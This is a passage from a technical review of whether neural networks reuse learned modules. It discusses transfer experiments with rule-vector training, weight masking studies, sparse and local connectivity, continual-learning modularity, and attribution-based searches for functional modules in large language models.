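Yang and colleagues trained 20 networks of 128 ReLU units on Go, Delayed Go and Anti, and another 20 on three context-dependent decision tasks. All 40 networks reached at least 97% accuracy. The researchers then trained both groups on two tasks they had left out. Delayed Anti recombines the first set of tasks, and a fourth context-dependent task recombines the second.

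Networks from the related set learned a new task substantially faster. Each set was related to one new task and unrelated to the other, so the advantage can't come from pretraining in general. But training changed every weight, so the advantage could still come from a good starting point, and the finished network may have kept little of the old solution.

Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment and trained only the rule weights. Only the new task's line is active during its trials, so the network had to learn just 128 numbers. Networks with related pretraining could still learn the new task, so unreachable silent units don't rule out learning this way, at least in these ReLU networks.

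Networks pretrained on context-dependent decisions slowly learned Delayed Anti when only their rule weights were trained, although they had never practised reversing a direction. According to a preliminary analysis, they used units whose preferred stimulus and response directions happened to differ. So training only the rule weights can produce a solution from units that never formed a module for the subtask. Success after such training doesn't prove that a network reused a learned module, and the speed of learning matters as much as the final score.

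### Learning tasks one after another

Freezing the old weights makes forgetting impossible. Yang and colleagues also trained networks on seven tasks in sequence, with 400,000 trials for each task, and let all the weights change. To protect earlier tasks, they added a penalty

$$\ell_{\text{cont}} = c\sum_k \Omega_k\,(\theta_k - \tilde{\theta}_k)^2$$

where $\tilde{\theta}_k$ is the value of weight $k$ after the previous task and $\Omega_k$ measures how much that weight contributed to learning so far. Important weights are expensive to change and unimportant ones are cheap.

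With the penalty, networks could still perform Delayed Go well after learning five more tasks. They also acquired the context-dependent tasks much more slowly. Persistence thus came from the training rule, without any special wiring, and it had a cost. (Yang and colleagues had to make the decision tasks easier to get the sequence to work at all.)

One example network performed well on three decision tasks before it had trained on them. In these tasks, the correct response is toward the stronger of two stimuli. A network that can do the Go task may already respond toward the tallest bump of activity on its input rings, which would be enough for the new tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest more generally that the decision tasks rely on structures a network can learn from other tasks.

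Sequential training with protection blended the units' roles in the two context-dependent tasks, leaving only small groups of units specific to each. Networks in which only some of the weights could change gave a similar result, as did recordings from the frontal eye field of monkeys performing comparable tasks. Functional modules were therefore clearest when networks practised all their tasks together, and were blurred when tasks arrived in sequence, which is the case that reuse is supposed to help with. Searching for clean clusters would be a poor way to judge how well a network trained this way reuses what it has learned.

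### Which motifs are enough?

Driscoll and colleagues ran the most detailed transfer experiments. They trained networks on 14 tasks and held out Delayed Anti because each of its periods shares a motif with some other task. The networks then learned Delayed Anti with everything frozen except the new rule vector, which in a network of 256 units makes up 256 of about 71,700 parameters, or less than 0.4%.

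They then varied the pretraining, with five networks in each condition:

| Pretraining | Relevant subtasks learned | Learning of Delayed Anti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | reversal and memory | fast |
| Anti and Delayed Go | reversal and memory | about as fast and as accurate |
| Go and Delayed Go | memory only | much slower and more variable |
| None | none | much slower, or failed |

The important comparison is between the second and third rows. Both groups had learned two tasks and had learned to hold a direction in memory, but only one had learned to reverse that direction. That group learned the new task much faster.

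The fixed points explain the difference. In networks already trained on Anti and Delayed Go, activity in the new task occupied nearly the same subspace as in Anti during the stimulus period, and nearly the same subspace as in Delayed Go during the memory period. When Driscoll and colleagues interpolated between the old rule inputs and the new one, the relevant fixed points moved smoothly. The new rule input had combined the stimulus-period dynamics of Anti with the memory-period dynamics of Delayed Go.

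Networks without the reversal motif sometimes learned the task anyway. They kept the old memory ring but formed a new fixed point for the stimulus period, and interpolation from Go to the new task crossed a bifurcation. The recurrent weights were frozen, so the new rule vector must have produced this behaviour using weights trained for other tasks. This is possible because a change in constant input can create or destroy fixed points, as in the earlier one-unit example. But learning without the motif was slow and unreliable, which suggests that the motif was useful for the new task.

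A second held-out task gave a similar result. Networks trained on every task except one of the two context-dependent decision tasks then learned that task by reusing the stimulus fixed point and the plane attractor from the other. The new rule moved the fixed point to suit the held-out task's type of stimulus.

### Where transfer fails

Driscoll and colleagues then held out each of the 15 tasks in turn. As a baseline, they trained a separate network from scratch on each task, with all its weights free to change. They compared the errors once early in training and once late.

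They also scored how unusual each task was. For each period of a task, they found the most similar period in any other task, using correlations between the units' variances. They based the task's score on its least similar period, so a single period can make a task count as unusual.

Pretraining helped with nearly all tasks early in training. Later, frozen weights put the pretrained networks at a disadvantage on the most unusual tasks. Networks that trained only a rule vector never learned DMS and DNMS as well as the baseline networks, which trained all their weights. The reaction-time version of Anti also had an unusual period, but networks learned it easily with either method, so a task without a close relative isn't necessarily hard.

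For DMS and DNMS, the old solutions persisted but weren't sufficient. Premise 1 fails here, since these tasks apparently need a step that the network didn't learn from the other 14. An anatomical module for an old subtask would have been no more useful than a functional one.

Frozen weights can't be overwritten, so the experiments test sufficiency and access but assume persistence. The baseline lacks both pretraining and frozen weights, so comparing against it can't separate their effects. The experiment with different sets of pretraining tasks is therefore more convincing.

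Driscoll and colleagues let every unit connect to every other, with no distance penalty or other pressure toward modular wiring. So reuse requires neither a spatial layout nor imposed modules, and premise 4 does not hold in general. However, their networks did have strong recurrent connections, so it remains unclear whether coupling makes reuse easier.

### Other ways to reach an old solution

A constant rule vector is only one way to gain access to frozen weights. The model in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* has a small network that turns parts of a larger one up and down. The larger network's recurrent matrix is

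$$\mathbf{W}(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(t)\,\boldsymbol{\ell}_k\mathbf{r}_k^\top$$

where the vectors $\boldsymbol{\ell}_k$ and $\mathbf{r}_k$ define $K$ fixed components, and the small network sets their strengths $s_k(t)$ from moment to moment. (Here $\mathbf{r}_k$ is not a rule vector.) The researchers trained the pair on Go, Anti and Delayed Go, froze the larger network of 100 units, and retrained only the small network of 20 units on Delayed Anti.

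This worked more consistently than retraining all the input weights of an ordinary network with a similar recurrent matrix, even though the ordinary network had more weights to retrain. Having more adjustable weights therefore does not guarantee better access. But the two models also differed during the original training, so the modulated network may have learned components that were easier to recombine.

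Written instructions can let a network perform a new task without retraining. Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, replaced task labels with written instructions, which a pretrained language model turned into input patterns. Their best models averaged 83% correct on tasks they had not been trained on, using only the instructions. A one-hot label for a new task uses an input whose weights were never trained, but a new instruction can resemble instructions used in training, so its input pattern passes through trained weights. The language model then does part of the work of finding the right combination of modules.

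### Networks that learn the same sum twice

All the tasks in the battery use the same stimulus lines and outputs, which makes modules unusually easy to access. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested networks without that advantage and found much less reuse.

They looked for modules among weights instead of units. Two tasks can share a unit but use it for different computations, through different incoming weights. Clustering units by task variance can't reveal this difference.

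To find the weights that a subtask needs, Csordás and colleagues freeze a trained network and give each weight a trainable number $l_i$. The probability of keeping the weight is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}},$$

which starts at 0.9. During mask training, they repeatedly draw a random choice to keep or remove each weight, measure the error on the subtask, and adjust the $l_i$ to reduce that error plus a penalty $\alpha\sum_i l_i$. The penalty pushes out weights that the subtask can do without. At the end, they keep every weight with a probability above one half. The choice is all or nothing because a mask that could rescale weights might build a new function instead of revealing an old one.

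In the simplest experiment, a network receives four numbers and has to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, both modulo 100. Each pair has its own input and output units. One adder could serve both pairs if the network routed the numbers to it. Csordás and colleagues found a mask for the first sum, then inverted it to remove every weight the first sum needs. If the network had a single adder, removing those weights should ruin both sums.

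| Network | Accuracy on the first sum | Accuracy on the second sum |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM, both pairs at once | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | 4% | 96% |

Before the removal, all the networks scored 100% on both sums, and guessing would give 1%. The networks had learned addition twice. The last row matters most because that LSTM (a gated recurrent network) received one pair at a time, so it could have reused the same adder, but it didn't. When an LSTM receives both pairs at once, there is a reason to compute the sums in parallel.

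In networks trained to do both addition and multiplication with the same input and output units, the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

### Old weights within reach but unused

Another of their experiments resembles the change of stimulus code described above. All the tasks use the same images of handwritten digits, but each shuffles the pixels in its own way. A new first layer could undo the shuffle, and every later layer could stay the same.

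Csordás and colleagues made reuse as easy as they could by resetting the first layer for every task and freezing the later weights that earlier tasks had used. Each new task could then use those weights or free ones. The networks shared few weights between tasks until free ones ran out. Sharing then rose, especially in the small output layer.

The old weights persisted and were in principle sufficient. When Csordás and colleagues gave old weights a starting probability of about 0.88 and free weights only 0.27, the later layers shared a significant part of their weights, so the lack of reuse came from what training favoured rather than from a limit on what the weights could do. Rule-only training adjusts nothing but the rule, so the network has to use its old weights.

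Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring the second pair of numbers into the adder's input format, then send the answer to different outputs. In an ordinary network, the same weights have to both move and transform the data, and training rarely finds weights that move data without changing it.

This explanation fits the 20-task battery well. Yang and colleagues found separate clusters for decisions about ring 1 and decisions about ring 2, although the decision is the same. This resembles the two adders, where the network learned one computation twice, once for each set of input lines. The context-dependent tasks also had a group of units, closer to the shared outputs, that served both rings. But shared lines can't fully explain reuse, because Driscoll and colleagues found that only tasks with similar computations shared motifs,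 even though all their tasks had the same inputs and outputs. Shared lines seem to make reuse possible, and the similarity between computations then determines what the network reuses.

Csordás and colleagues' evidence from language tasks is harder to interpret. In SCAN, a network translates artificial commands into actions, so "jump twice" becomes two jump actions. They trained networks on the full range of commands, then trained masks on a restricted set in which "jump" never appears with other words. The masked networks did badly on the missing combinations, and in an LSTM the mask had removed almost half the output weights for the jump action. They infer that the network had special weights for particular combinations instead of general rules.

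Another possibility is that the penalty, which favors the smallest set of weights that solves the restricted commands, selects a shortcut the intact network doesn't normally use. If so, the mask would damage even a general solution. The addition experiment avoids this problem because the weights left after the inversion still computed the second sum almost perfectly.

### Shared subspaces in monkeys

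Tafazoli and colleagues recorded from the brains of monkeys whose tasks posed a small routing problem of this kind. Neuroscience News' *Brain Rebuilds New Skills Using “Cognitive LEGO Blocks”* reports that a monkey had to judge whether a shape looked more like a bunny or a "T", or whether its colour was more red or more green. The two colour tasks required different eye movements, so an animal that used one colour mechanism for both would have to send its result to different responses depending on the task.

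The shared formats for colour and for eye movements in the lateral prefrontal cortex, described earlier, are what reuse should look like, unlike the duplicated adders. However, the stimuli arrived through the same eyes in every task, so the animals only had to reroute the output, while the double-addition networks had to reroute both input and output.

Other recordings, by contrast, suggested that the components of working memory are specific to each task, according to *Compositional architecture*. The paper re-examines the question at the population level and describes orthogonal codes for task context and spatial memory in the prefrontal cortex. Such codes could reconcile the two findings. If the population activity is $\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{c}_{\text{task}} + \mathbf{m}_\theta$, where the task signal $\mathbf{c}_{\text{task}}$ is orthogonal to the memory $\mathbf{m}_\theta$ of direction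 $\theta$, a single neuron can carry some of both signals, so its activity changes with the task, but a readout along the memory directions still recovers $\theta$ in the same way in every task.

None of these recordings measures the benefit of sharing. The monkeys in the experiment by Tafazoli and colleagues had trained on all three tasks, so the common formats might have helped them learn the later tasks or might have developed only after long practice with all of them. To find out, researchers could teach an animal the shape task and one colour task, then add the second colour task and record from the first day of training on it. If the animal reuses the old colour format, that format should be active from the first day, and the animal should learn the new task faster than one without the earlier colour training.

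In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, Laura Driscoll says that animals may learn from a curriculum by reusing motifs. If they do, the order in which an animal learns its tasks should affect both its speed and its strategy. Driscoll plans to test this in mice, which may provide evidence on the second prediction. Mac Shine, a neurobiologist at the University of Sydney who was not involved in the network study, cautions that learning in both networks and animals depends heavily on the inputs, and that it is not yet clear how well the motifs match what animals learn.

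## Does connection structure make learning and transfer better?

Driscoll and colleagues showed in transfer experiments that networks can reuse old solutions even when no anatomical structure is imposed on them. Those experiments don't test Liu and colleagues' claim that anatomical modules are the better basis for future tasks.

Better wiring could help a network learn its training tasks faster, learn a new task from what it already knows (transfer), or maintain its performance on old tasks while it learns new ones (retention). A network that learns everything faster will also learn new tasks faster, even if it reuses nothing.

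### Local connections and learning speed

Khona and colleagues placed the units of an RNN on a two-dimensional sheet and allowed a recurrent weight only between units at most a distance $d$ apart. They chose the permitted connections before training and enforced the choice after every gradient step:

$$\mathbf{W} \leftarrow \mathbf{G} \odot \mathbf{W}$$

The mask $\mathbf{G}$ is 1 where a connection is allowed and 0 elsewhere. Unlike the distance penalty of Liu and colleagues, it does not depend on the tasks. With 2,500 units and $d = 10$, each unit receives 317 recurrent connections instead of 2,500.

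The networks then trained on the 84 tasks of Mod-Cog. After 10,000 gradient steps, the results were as follows:

| Network | Nonzero recurrent weights | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Local, 2,500 units, $d = 10$ | 792,000 | 0.815 |
| Local, 2,500 units, $d = 6$ | 282,000 | 0.799 |
| Dense, 2,500 units | 6,250,000 | 0.71 |
| Dense, 676 units | 457,000 | 0.69 |
| Best of four L1 penalties, 2,500 units | 687,000 | 0.73 |

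Having fewer weights to train doesn't explain the difference, because the small dense network has fewer weights in total than the local network with $d = 6$ and does worse. Ending up sparse isn't enough either. The best L1 network finished with nearly as many recurrent weights as the local network with $d = 10$, but it barely beat the dense network. It started with all 6.25 million weights, so training had to determine which ones to remove while the network was still learning the tasks.

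Khona and colleagues suggest that the local networks benefit from having many units, which give them a large space to compute in, but few weights to learn. When $d$ was very small, however, performance on Mod-Cog fell to about the level of the dense network.

The table shows a single point in training, and the L1 networks improve more slowly, so that gap might be smaller later. But the best local networks also reached a higher final level of performance than dense networks of the same size.

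### A random graph does almost as well

Khona and colleagues then swapped the local mask for a random one with the same number of incoming connections per unit. At a density of about 4%, the random networks performed as well as the local ones or slightly worse, and both did much better than dense networks. Most of the gain therefore comes from sparsity and very little from locality.

Learning speed hardly depends on how many steps a signal needs to cross the network, which is striking because the two graphs differ so much in this respect. The weight counts in the table fit a sheet whose edges wrap around, so that every unit has an equally large neighbourhood. On such a sheet with $d = 6$, the most distant units are about 35 grid spacings apart, and a signal needs at least six steps to travel between them. In a random graph with the same 113 connections per unit, two steps reach nearly every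 unit, since $113^2$ is 12,769, far more than the 2,500 units in the network.

Khona and colleagues found the same result for graphs between the two extremes, in which they fixed the total number of connections, made some of them local and placed the rest at random. The mix made no significant difference after 1,000 steps, and the fully local network was slightly ahead after 2,000. Locality does help at small $d$, and they suspect this is because the random graphs have broken into disconnected pieces.

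These experiments test locality more than modularity. Every unit on a wrapped sheet has the same arrangement of neighbors, so the mask contains no boundaries between groups. Groups could still form in the trained weights, but the comparison does not show that they made the faster networks faster.

On the 20-task battery, the uncoupled pool of autapses learned faster than a dense network. It learned faster still when Khona and colleagues fixed every autapse at a weight of 1 and trained only the input and output weights and biases. Learning speed on the training tasks is therefore poor evidence for anatomical modules. Khona and colleagues did not test transfer to new tasks.

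### Wiring that the tasks produce

Masks chosen in advance can't reflect what the tasks have in common. Wu, Deng and colleagues instead studied the wiring that training produces, in *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (preprint 2025; *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They trained RNNs on a single cognitive task, on several tasks at once, or on several tasks introduced one after another.

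Networks trained on several tasks became more modular than networks trained on one, especially when the tasks exceeded what the network could represent. Incremental training produced the most modular networks, which also still performed better than the others when the researchers selectively pruned connections.

In an early version of the project, *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, Wu and Gu (2024) trained networks on different numbers of tasks from the 20-task battery and calculated the modularity score $Q$ from the absolute values of the recurrent weights. Networks with 64 or 32 units performed the tasks well, and $Q$ had no apparent relation to the number of tasks. Networks with 25 or 16 units, whose capacity the tasks exceeded, performed less well, and $Q$ rose with the number of tasks. Networks trained on only three tasks were about as modular as the others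 at 64 units but clearly less modular at 16.

Wu and Gu interpret this as an adaptation that may let a small network reuse its circuits. The result is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't establish it, because load and modularity were related in the networks that performed worse on average. Pressure on capacity could cause modular wiring even if the wiring doesn't help the network.

In a second experiment, Wu and Gu started with 84 unconnected units and added ten connections every 500 batches until there were 800, about 11% of all possible connections. Other networks had all 800 from the start. The growing networks became more modular whether the connections favoured short distances, were random or mixed the two. Performance also varied more with modularity in the growing networks.

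The result for incremental training seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that learning tasks in sequence blurred the functional groups in their networks. But Yang and colleagues measured which units were active in two decision tasks, while Wu, Deng and colleagues measured how the connections were arranged. A network could develop denser groups of connections while more of its units served both tasks. Yang and colleagues also used a different training method, which penalised changes to weights that earlier tasks had relied on.

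### Keeping the connections and resetting the weights

Wu, Deng and colleagues also came closest to testing whether learned wiring helps later learning. Shi and colleagues describe the test as keeping a network's learned modular connection mask, reinitializing its weights and training it again. The learned masks improved later learning, particularly when capacity was limited.

If this result holds up, the placement of connections is useful even without the learned weights. Resetting the weights erases what the network had learned to compute, including any ring attractor that stored a direction, so the network has to learn every subtask again, though with a better connection structure. This isn't reuse of a learned solution, and it leaves open whether the modules' old solutions would have been worth keeping.

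If the reset includes the input and output weights, nothing links a particular group of units to memory, reversal or any other job. By permutation symmetry, shuffling the labels of the units in the mask would make no difference on average. Any benefit therefore has to come from the overall shape of the graph, such as how many groups it has and how densely they connect, and not from what each group used to do.

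In their account, Shi and colleagues give neither the size of the improvement nor the masks they compared against. The comparison matters because a learned modular mask is also sparse, and random sparse masks already beat dense networks on Mod-Cog. A fair control needs the same number of connections as the learned mask. Ideally, each unit would also have the same number of incoming and outgoing connections as it does in the learned mask, which may contain a few highly connected units that help for reasons unrelated to modules.

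### Rebuilding a learned calculation from its parts

Shi and colleagues instead kept the learned weights. Their feedforward networks take two seven-bit binary numbers, $a$ and $b$, and compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ on separate outputs.

To find the weights behind one rule, they silenced each weight in turn and scored it by how much that rule's output changed. In every layer they kept the weights in the top quarter of the scores, except any with virtually no effect, and silenced the rest. The remaining subnetwork kept much of the accuracy on its own rule but did worse on the others. A stronger L1 penalty during training made the subnetworks much smaller with little loss of accuracy.

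They then connected subnetworks to rebuild the last rule in two ways:

$$a(a+b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad a^2 + ab$$

In the left-hand version, the addition subnetwork computes $a+b$. The researchers round each output bit to 0 or 1, pair the result with the original $a$, and feed both to the multiplication subnetwork. With $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, this gives 8, then 24. The right-hand version computes $a^2 = 9$ and $ab = 15$ separately and adds them. No weights change. With the two strongest penalties, both versions did at least as well on this rule as the intact network.

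This is good evidence that the subnetworks carry out usable calculations and don't just correlate with them, because there was no retraining that could have supplied a missing step.

It still doesn't show transfer to a new task, mainly because $a(a+b)$ was among the five rules the network had trained on from the beginning. The network learned its weights for addition and multiplication while also learning to combine the two operations, and some of the selected weights may serve several rules. A cleaner test would be to train a network on only the first four rules, extract the parts, and then build $a(a+b)$ from them.

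The researchers also did the routing themselves. They decided where each result should go, converted it back into the input format and ran it through the network again. Csordás and colleagues had identified this step as the likely reason ordinary networks learn the same sum twice. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that reuse depends on compatible interfaces between the parts and on how the calculation is broken up.

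The result doesn't support anatomical modules either. The units have no positions, and Shi and colleagues selected weights by their effect on the output, not by how strongly they connect a group of units. The subnetworks could be recombined even without a sparsity penalty, although they were then larger and more diffuse.

### Separate modules and forgetting

Separate modules help most clearly with retention. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, trained networks on task A, then task B, then returned to A. In each task, the network learns where six plants belong on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The angle between the summer and winter positions is the same for every plant, and this angle is the task's rule. Task B has new plants and a rule that is the same as A's, slightly different, or very different.

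Korte and colleagues used two kinds of network. One had 50 recurrent units in a single population, and the other had two unconnected modules of 25 units each, one for each task, with a shared output layer. They also multiplied the initial weights by a factor between 0.001 and 2. Large initial weights lead to high-dimensional activity, and small ones lead to low-dimensional activity.

With large initial weights, the two designs performed about equally well. With small initial weights, the single network lost accuracy on task A after learning a very different task B, but the modular network did not.

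The output weights of the single network show why the number of dimensions matters. Suppose the network makes an error $\mathbf{e}$ on a stimulus from task B, which produces the activity $\mathbf{h}_B$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the output weights by $-\eta\,\mathbf{e}\,\mathbf{h}_B^\top$. The response to a stimulus from task A, with activity $\mathbf{h}_A$, then changes by

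$$\Delta\mathbf{y}_A = -\eta\,\mathbf{e}\,(\mathbf{h}_B^\top\mathbf{h}_A)$$

If the two activity patterns are at right angles, the product in brackets is zero and this update does not damage A. The patterns for twelve stimuli can all be at right angles to one another only if the activity has at least twelve dimensions, so with fewer dimensions some patterns must overlap.

The modular network avoids the problem because its plants reach only the module for their own task, so module A receives an input of zero throughout task B. In Korte and colleagues' equations, there are no biases, and the activity resets between trials. If it resets to zero, the activity of module A is $\tanh(0) = 0$ at every step. The gradients for its weights, and for the output weights that read from it, are then zero, so training on B can't change anything that A depends on.

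In these equations, the shared output layer doesn't prevent the modules from acting as two independent systems, although Korte and colleagues say it does. (Biases in the actual code would allow some interference.) The retention therefore comes largely from routing the inputs by task, which requires identifying the current task. Korte and colleagues report that the overall pattern held when they changed the routing scheme or connected the modules, which suggests that partial separation also helps.

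However, the isolation that allows perfect retention can also limit transfer. When tasks A and B share a rule, a network could in principle carry it over from A to B, but module B has never been exposed to it. Transfer in the modular networks was low and varied little with how similar the tasks were.

Some older work does report both advantages. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026), a review that argues for modularity, describes networks that became modular under a penalty on connections and were more resistant to forgetting. It also covers simulations of evolution in which goals kept changing but shared the same subgoals. Modular structure emerged, and adaptation to new goals became much faster. Liu and colleagues' argument should be strongest in this setting. But the changing goals both produced the modules and selected for quick adaptation,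 so the modules may not have caused the faster adaptation.

### Built-in modules have to match the problem

Designers can also build modules into a network, which makes it possible to work out when the modules should help. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) solve this problem exactly for linear networks.

In their simplest example, each object has a size, a shape and a colour, each with two possible values, so there are eight objects. The network receives these three features and a label unique to the object. Some of its outputs depend only on the features, and others are specific to one object. A systematic solution computes the feature-dependent outputs from the features alone, so it also works for objects the network has never seen.

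Learning the rule from the features takes fewer objects than learning it from labels, which requires all eight. With feature values of −1 and +1, any three objects determine the rule unless two of them are exact opposites. Three objects chosen at random are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91%.

An ordinary network has no reason to ignore the labels, because they also predict the right answer in training. It follows from the exact solution that, after training on all eight objects, the share of a feature-dependent output that comes from the features is

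$$\frac{2^n}{2^n + k r^2}$$

for $n$ features and $k$ copies of a label with strength $r$. With three features and one label of strength 1, the share is 8/9. If the label has strength 3, it falls to 8/17, or 47%. The rest comes from the labels, and a new object's label has had no training.

A module that receives only the features and produces only the outputs that depend on them solves this problem completely. But Jarvis and colleagues show that the division has to be perfect. If labels can still reach the module, it mixes the two sources just as an ordinary network does. They found that their conclusions also held for convolutional networks that read handwritten numbers from 0 to 999.

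This is a serious problem for anatomical modules that emerge in training. Their boundaries depend on the training tasks and the penalty on wiring, so they may not suit a later task. A strongly coupled group with the wrong inputs could also make the wrong solution persist.

In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, a learner can identify the underlying modules from demonstrations without training on exponentially many combinations of them. If each task uses one or more of ten modules, for example, there are 1,023 possible combinations. The proof guarantees this only up to a linear transformation, so the learner may represent the modules as mixtures. That would be enough for reuse, but the network might not have a separate group of units for each module.

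When the built-in structure does match the task, the benefit may appear only on inputs unlike those in training. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compares architectures on tasks that combine several functions. The architectures performed about equally well within the training range, but the modular network did much better outside it. Its modules had learned the individual functions, apart from their scale.

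*How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization and Training Efficiency?* (Patil et al., 2025) found that sharing modules within a network improved generalisation and learning efficiency, and helped when data were scarce. The designs build in knowledge of the task's structure, which a network doesn't have for an unknown future task.

Modular architectures can also be hard to train. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024), an ordinary network outperformed a plain modular one at fitting sine waves, even though the task was modular. A special training method reversed the result. In *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024) report that a modular RNN trained faster than an equivalent ordinary one on a memory task, but the modular RNN was grown step by step as the task became harder. Because both studies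 used special training methods, neither advantage can be credited to the connection structure alone.

### The experiment that is still missing

A decisive test would compare networks that have the same sparsity and do the same things but differ in anatomy. The anatomical difference has to include how the units are coupled, not just where they lie. By permutation symmetry, two networks that differ only in the positions of their units will learn any later task equally fast, unless the later training penalises distance or lets inputs reach only some locations.

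The autapse results suggest how to do this without changing the functional groups. Since rule inputs can create those groups, a researcher could divide 400 units into ten groups of 40 in both a modular network and a control, and fix the rule weights so that each group is active in the same tasks in both. Every unit would receive 40 recurrent connections, for a total of 16,000 per network. In the modular network, 32 of the 40 would come from the unit's own group, for a $Q$ of about 0.7. In the control, only four would, for a $Q$ of about zero. After training, the researcher would keep only pairs of networks with similar accuracy and task variances.

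Mod-Cog already contains suitable new tasks. Its main version has separate interval and sequence tasks, and its 48 additional tasks combine the two. In one of them, the network has to remember a direction, shift it by an amount that depends on the length of the delay, and then produce a response that keeps drifting. Networks trained on the main version would have practised each part of this task but not the combination.

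The next step would be to change the correlations in the inputs. The directions on the two stimulus rings could usually be similar during the original training and independent afterwards. It would be worth changing the frequency of combinations separately from their range (which combinations occur at all), because only the range matters in Dorrell and colleagues' theory in *Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence*. Making rare combinations common might therefore leave the functional groups unchanged, while adding combinations that never occurred before could rearrange them.

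The researcher could then check whether the groups are still there, how well each network performs the old tasks before any retraining, and how quickly it learns a combined task when only the new rule vector can change. A second version would let all the weights change, then retest the old tasks to measure retention.

Each network also needs a copy with the same connections but newly reset weights. Both should be trained on the combined task with all weights free to change. Otherwise, the benefit of a good connection structure could be mistaken for reuse of what the network had learned. For example, the modular network might need 2,000 trials with its old weights and 10,000 after a reset, while the control needs 4,000 and 20,000. The modular network learns twice as fast, but keeping the old weights reduces the number of trials by 80% in both networks, so coupling has improved learning but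 not reuse. If Liu and colleagues are right, the modular network should have the larger percentage reduction, especially after the input correlations have changed.

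## What counts as a module in language models

Most current language models are transformers, which have no recurrent weights between the units of a layer and whose units have no positions in space. Liu and colleagues' definition of an anatomical module can therefore apply to them only if something else replaces coupling and spatial closeness.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each token separately. The hidden units of the MLP are the model's neurons. In simplified form, neuron $i$ reads the stream $\mathbf{x}$ along one direction and writes to it along another:

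$$z_i = \phi(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{x} \to \mathbf{x} + \sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

For shared function, a researcher can find the neurons that matter most for each task and count how many of them two tasks have in common. For coupling, the nearest equivalent is the weight path $\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ from a neuron $i$ to a neuron $j$ in a later layer. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ is (1, 0) and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is (0.8, 0.6), an activity of 1 in the first neuron adds 0.8 to the input of the second. If $\mathbf{e}_j$ is (0, 1), there is no direct path. (This ignores a rescaling step between layers, and there are also indirect paths through attention and other neurons.)

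These paths only run forward, so a group of neurons can't keep itself active by mutual excitation, as the units of a ring attractor can. Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, has 64 layers of 27,648 neurons and about 1.5 trillion direct paths. In a preliminary note on whether such connections matter, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that the downstream connections of a feature (a direction in activity that stands for a concept) predict whether boosting it will steer the model's behaviour.

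A neuron's only natural position is its layer. Because of permutation symmetry, researchers can reorder the neurons within a layer, along with their weights, without changing the network's output, so any spatial map of those neurons has to be imposed.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough search for functional modules in language models. The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains, which they chose to match four networks in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, such as subject-verb agreement, and twenty test formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine test physical reasoning and nine test social reasoning.

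Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, one pair changes "132 − 129 =" to "130 − 129 =", and another replaces a rubber duck dropped into a bath with an iron chain dropped into a pool. Han and colleagues kept only pairs in which a model solved both problems, and only tasks where it did so for at least 60% of pairs (chance is 25%).

They then scored each neuron by attribution patching:

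$$\text{attribution}_i = \big(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the model's output favors the original answer over the alternative. If a neuron's activity is 0.9 in the original and 0.1 in the alternative, and the gradient is 0.5, its score is 0.4. If the gradient were zero, the score would be zero however much the activity changed. Task variance doesn't include this effect on the output. Like task variance, the score misses a neuron that only signals which task is under way, because such a neuron is equally active in both versions.

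For each task, Han and colleagues selected the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons (between 1,311 and 2,523, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two tasks' sets with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 12.9% for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for pairs in different domains.

For two sets of equal size, an index of 12.9% means that they share about 23% of their members, and an index of 3.0% means that they share about 6%. So most of the top neurons for one task are not among the top neurons for another task in the same domain. Even 6% is far more than the 0.1% that two random selections from the whole model would share. The modules partly overlap, much like the clusters in the 20-task battery.

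Most of the selected neurons were in the middle and later layers, and only language neurons were also common in the early layers. The method probably contributes to this, because it scores neurons at the last token before the answer and so misses computation on earlier tokens.

Hierarchical clustering of the overlaps gave four groups that largely matched the four domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.78. Han and colleagues set the algorithm to stop at four groups, so the result doesn't show that the overlaps naturally fall into four.

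### Replacing activity and silencing it

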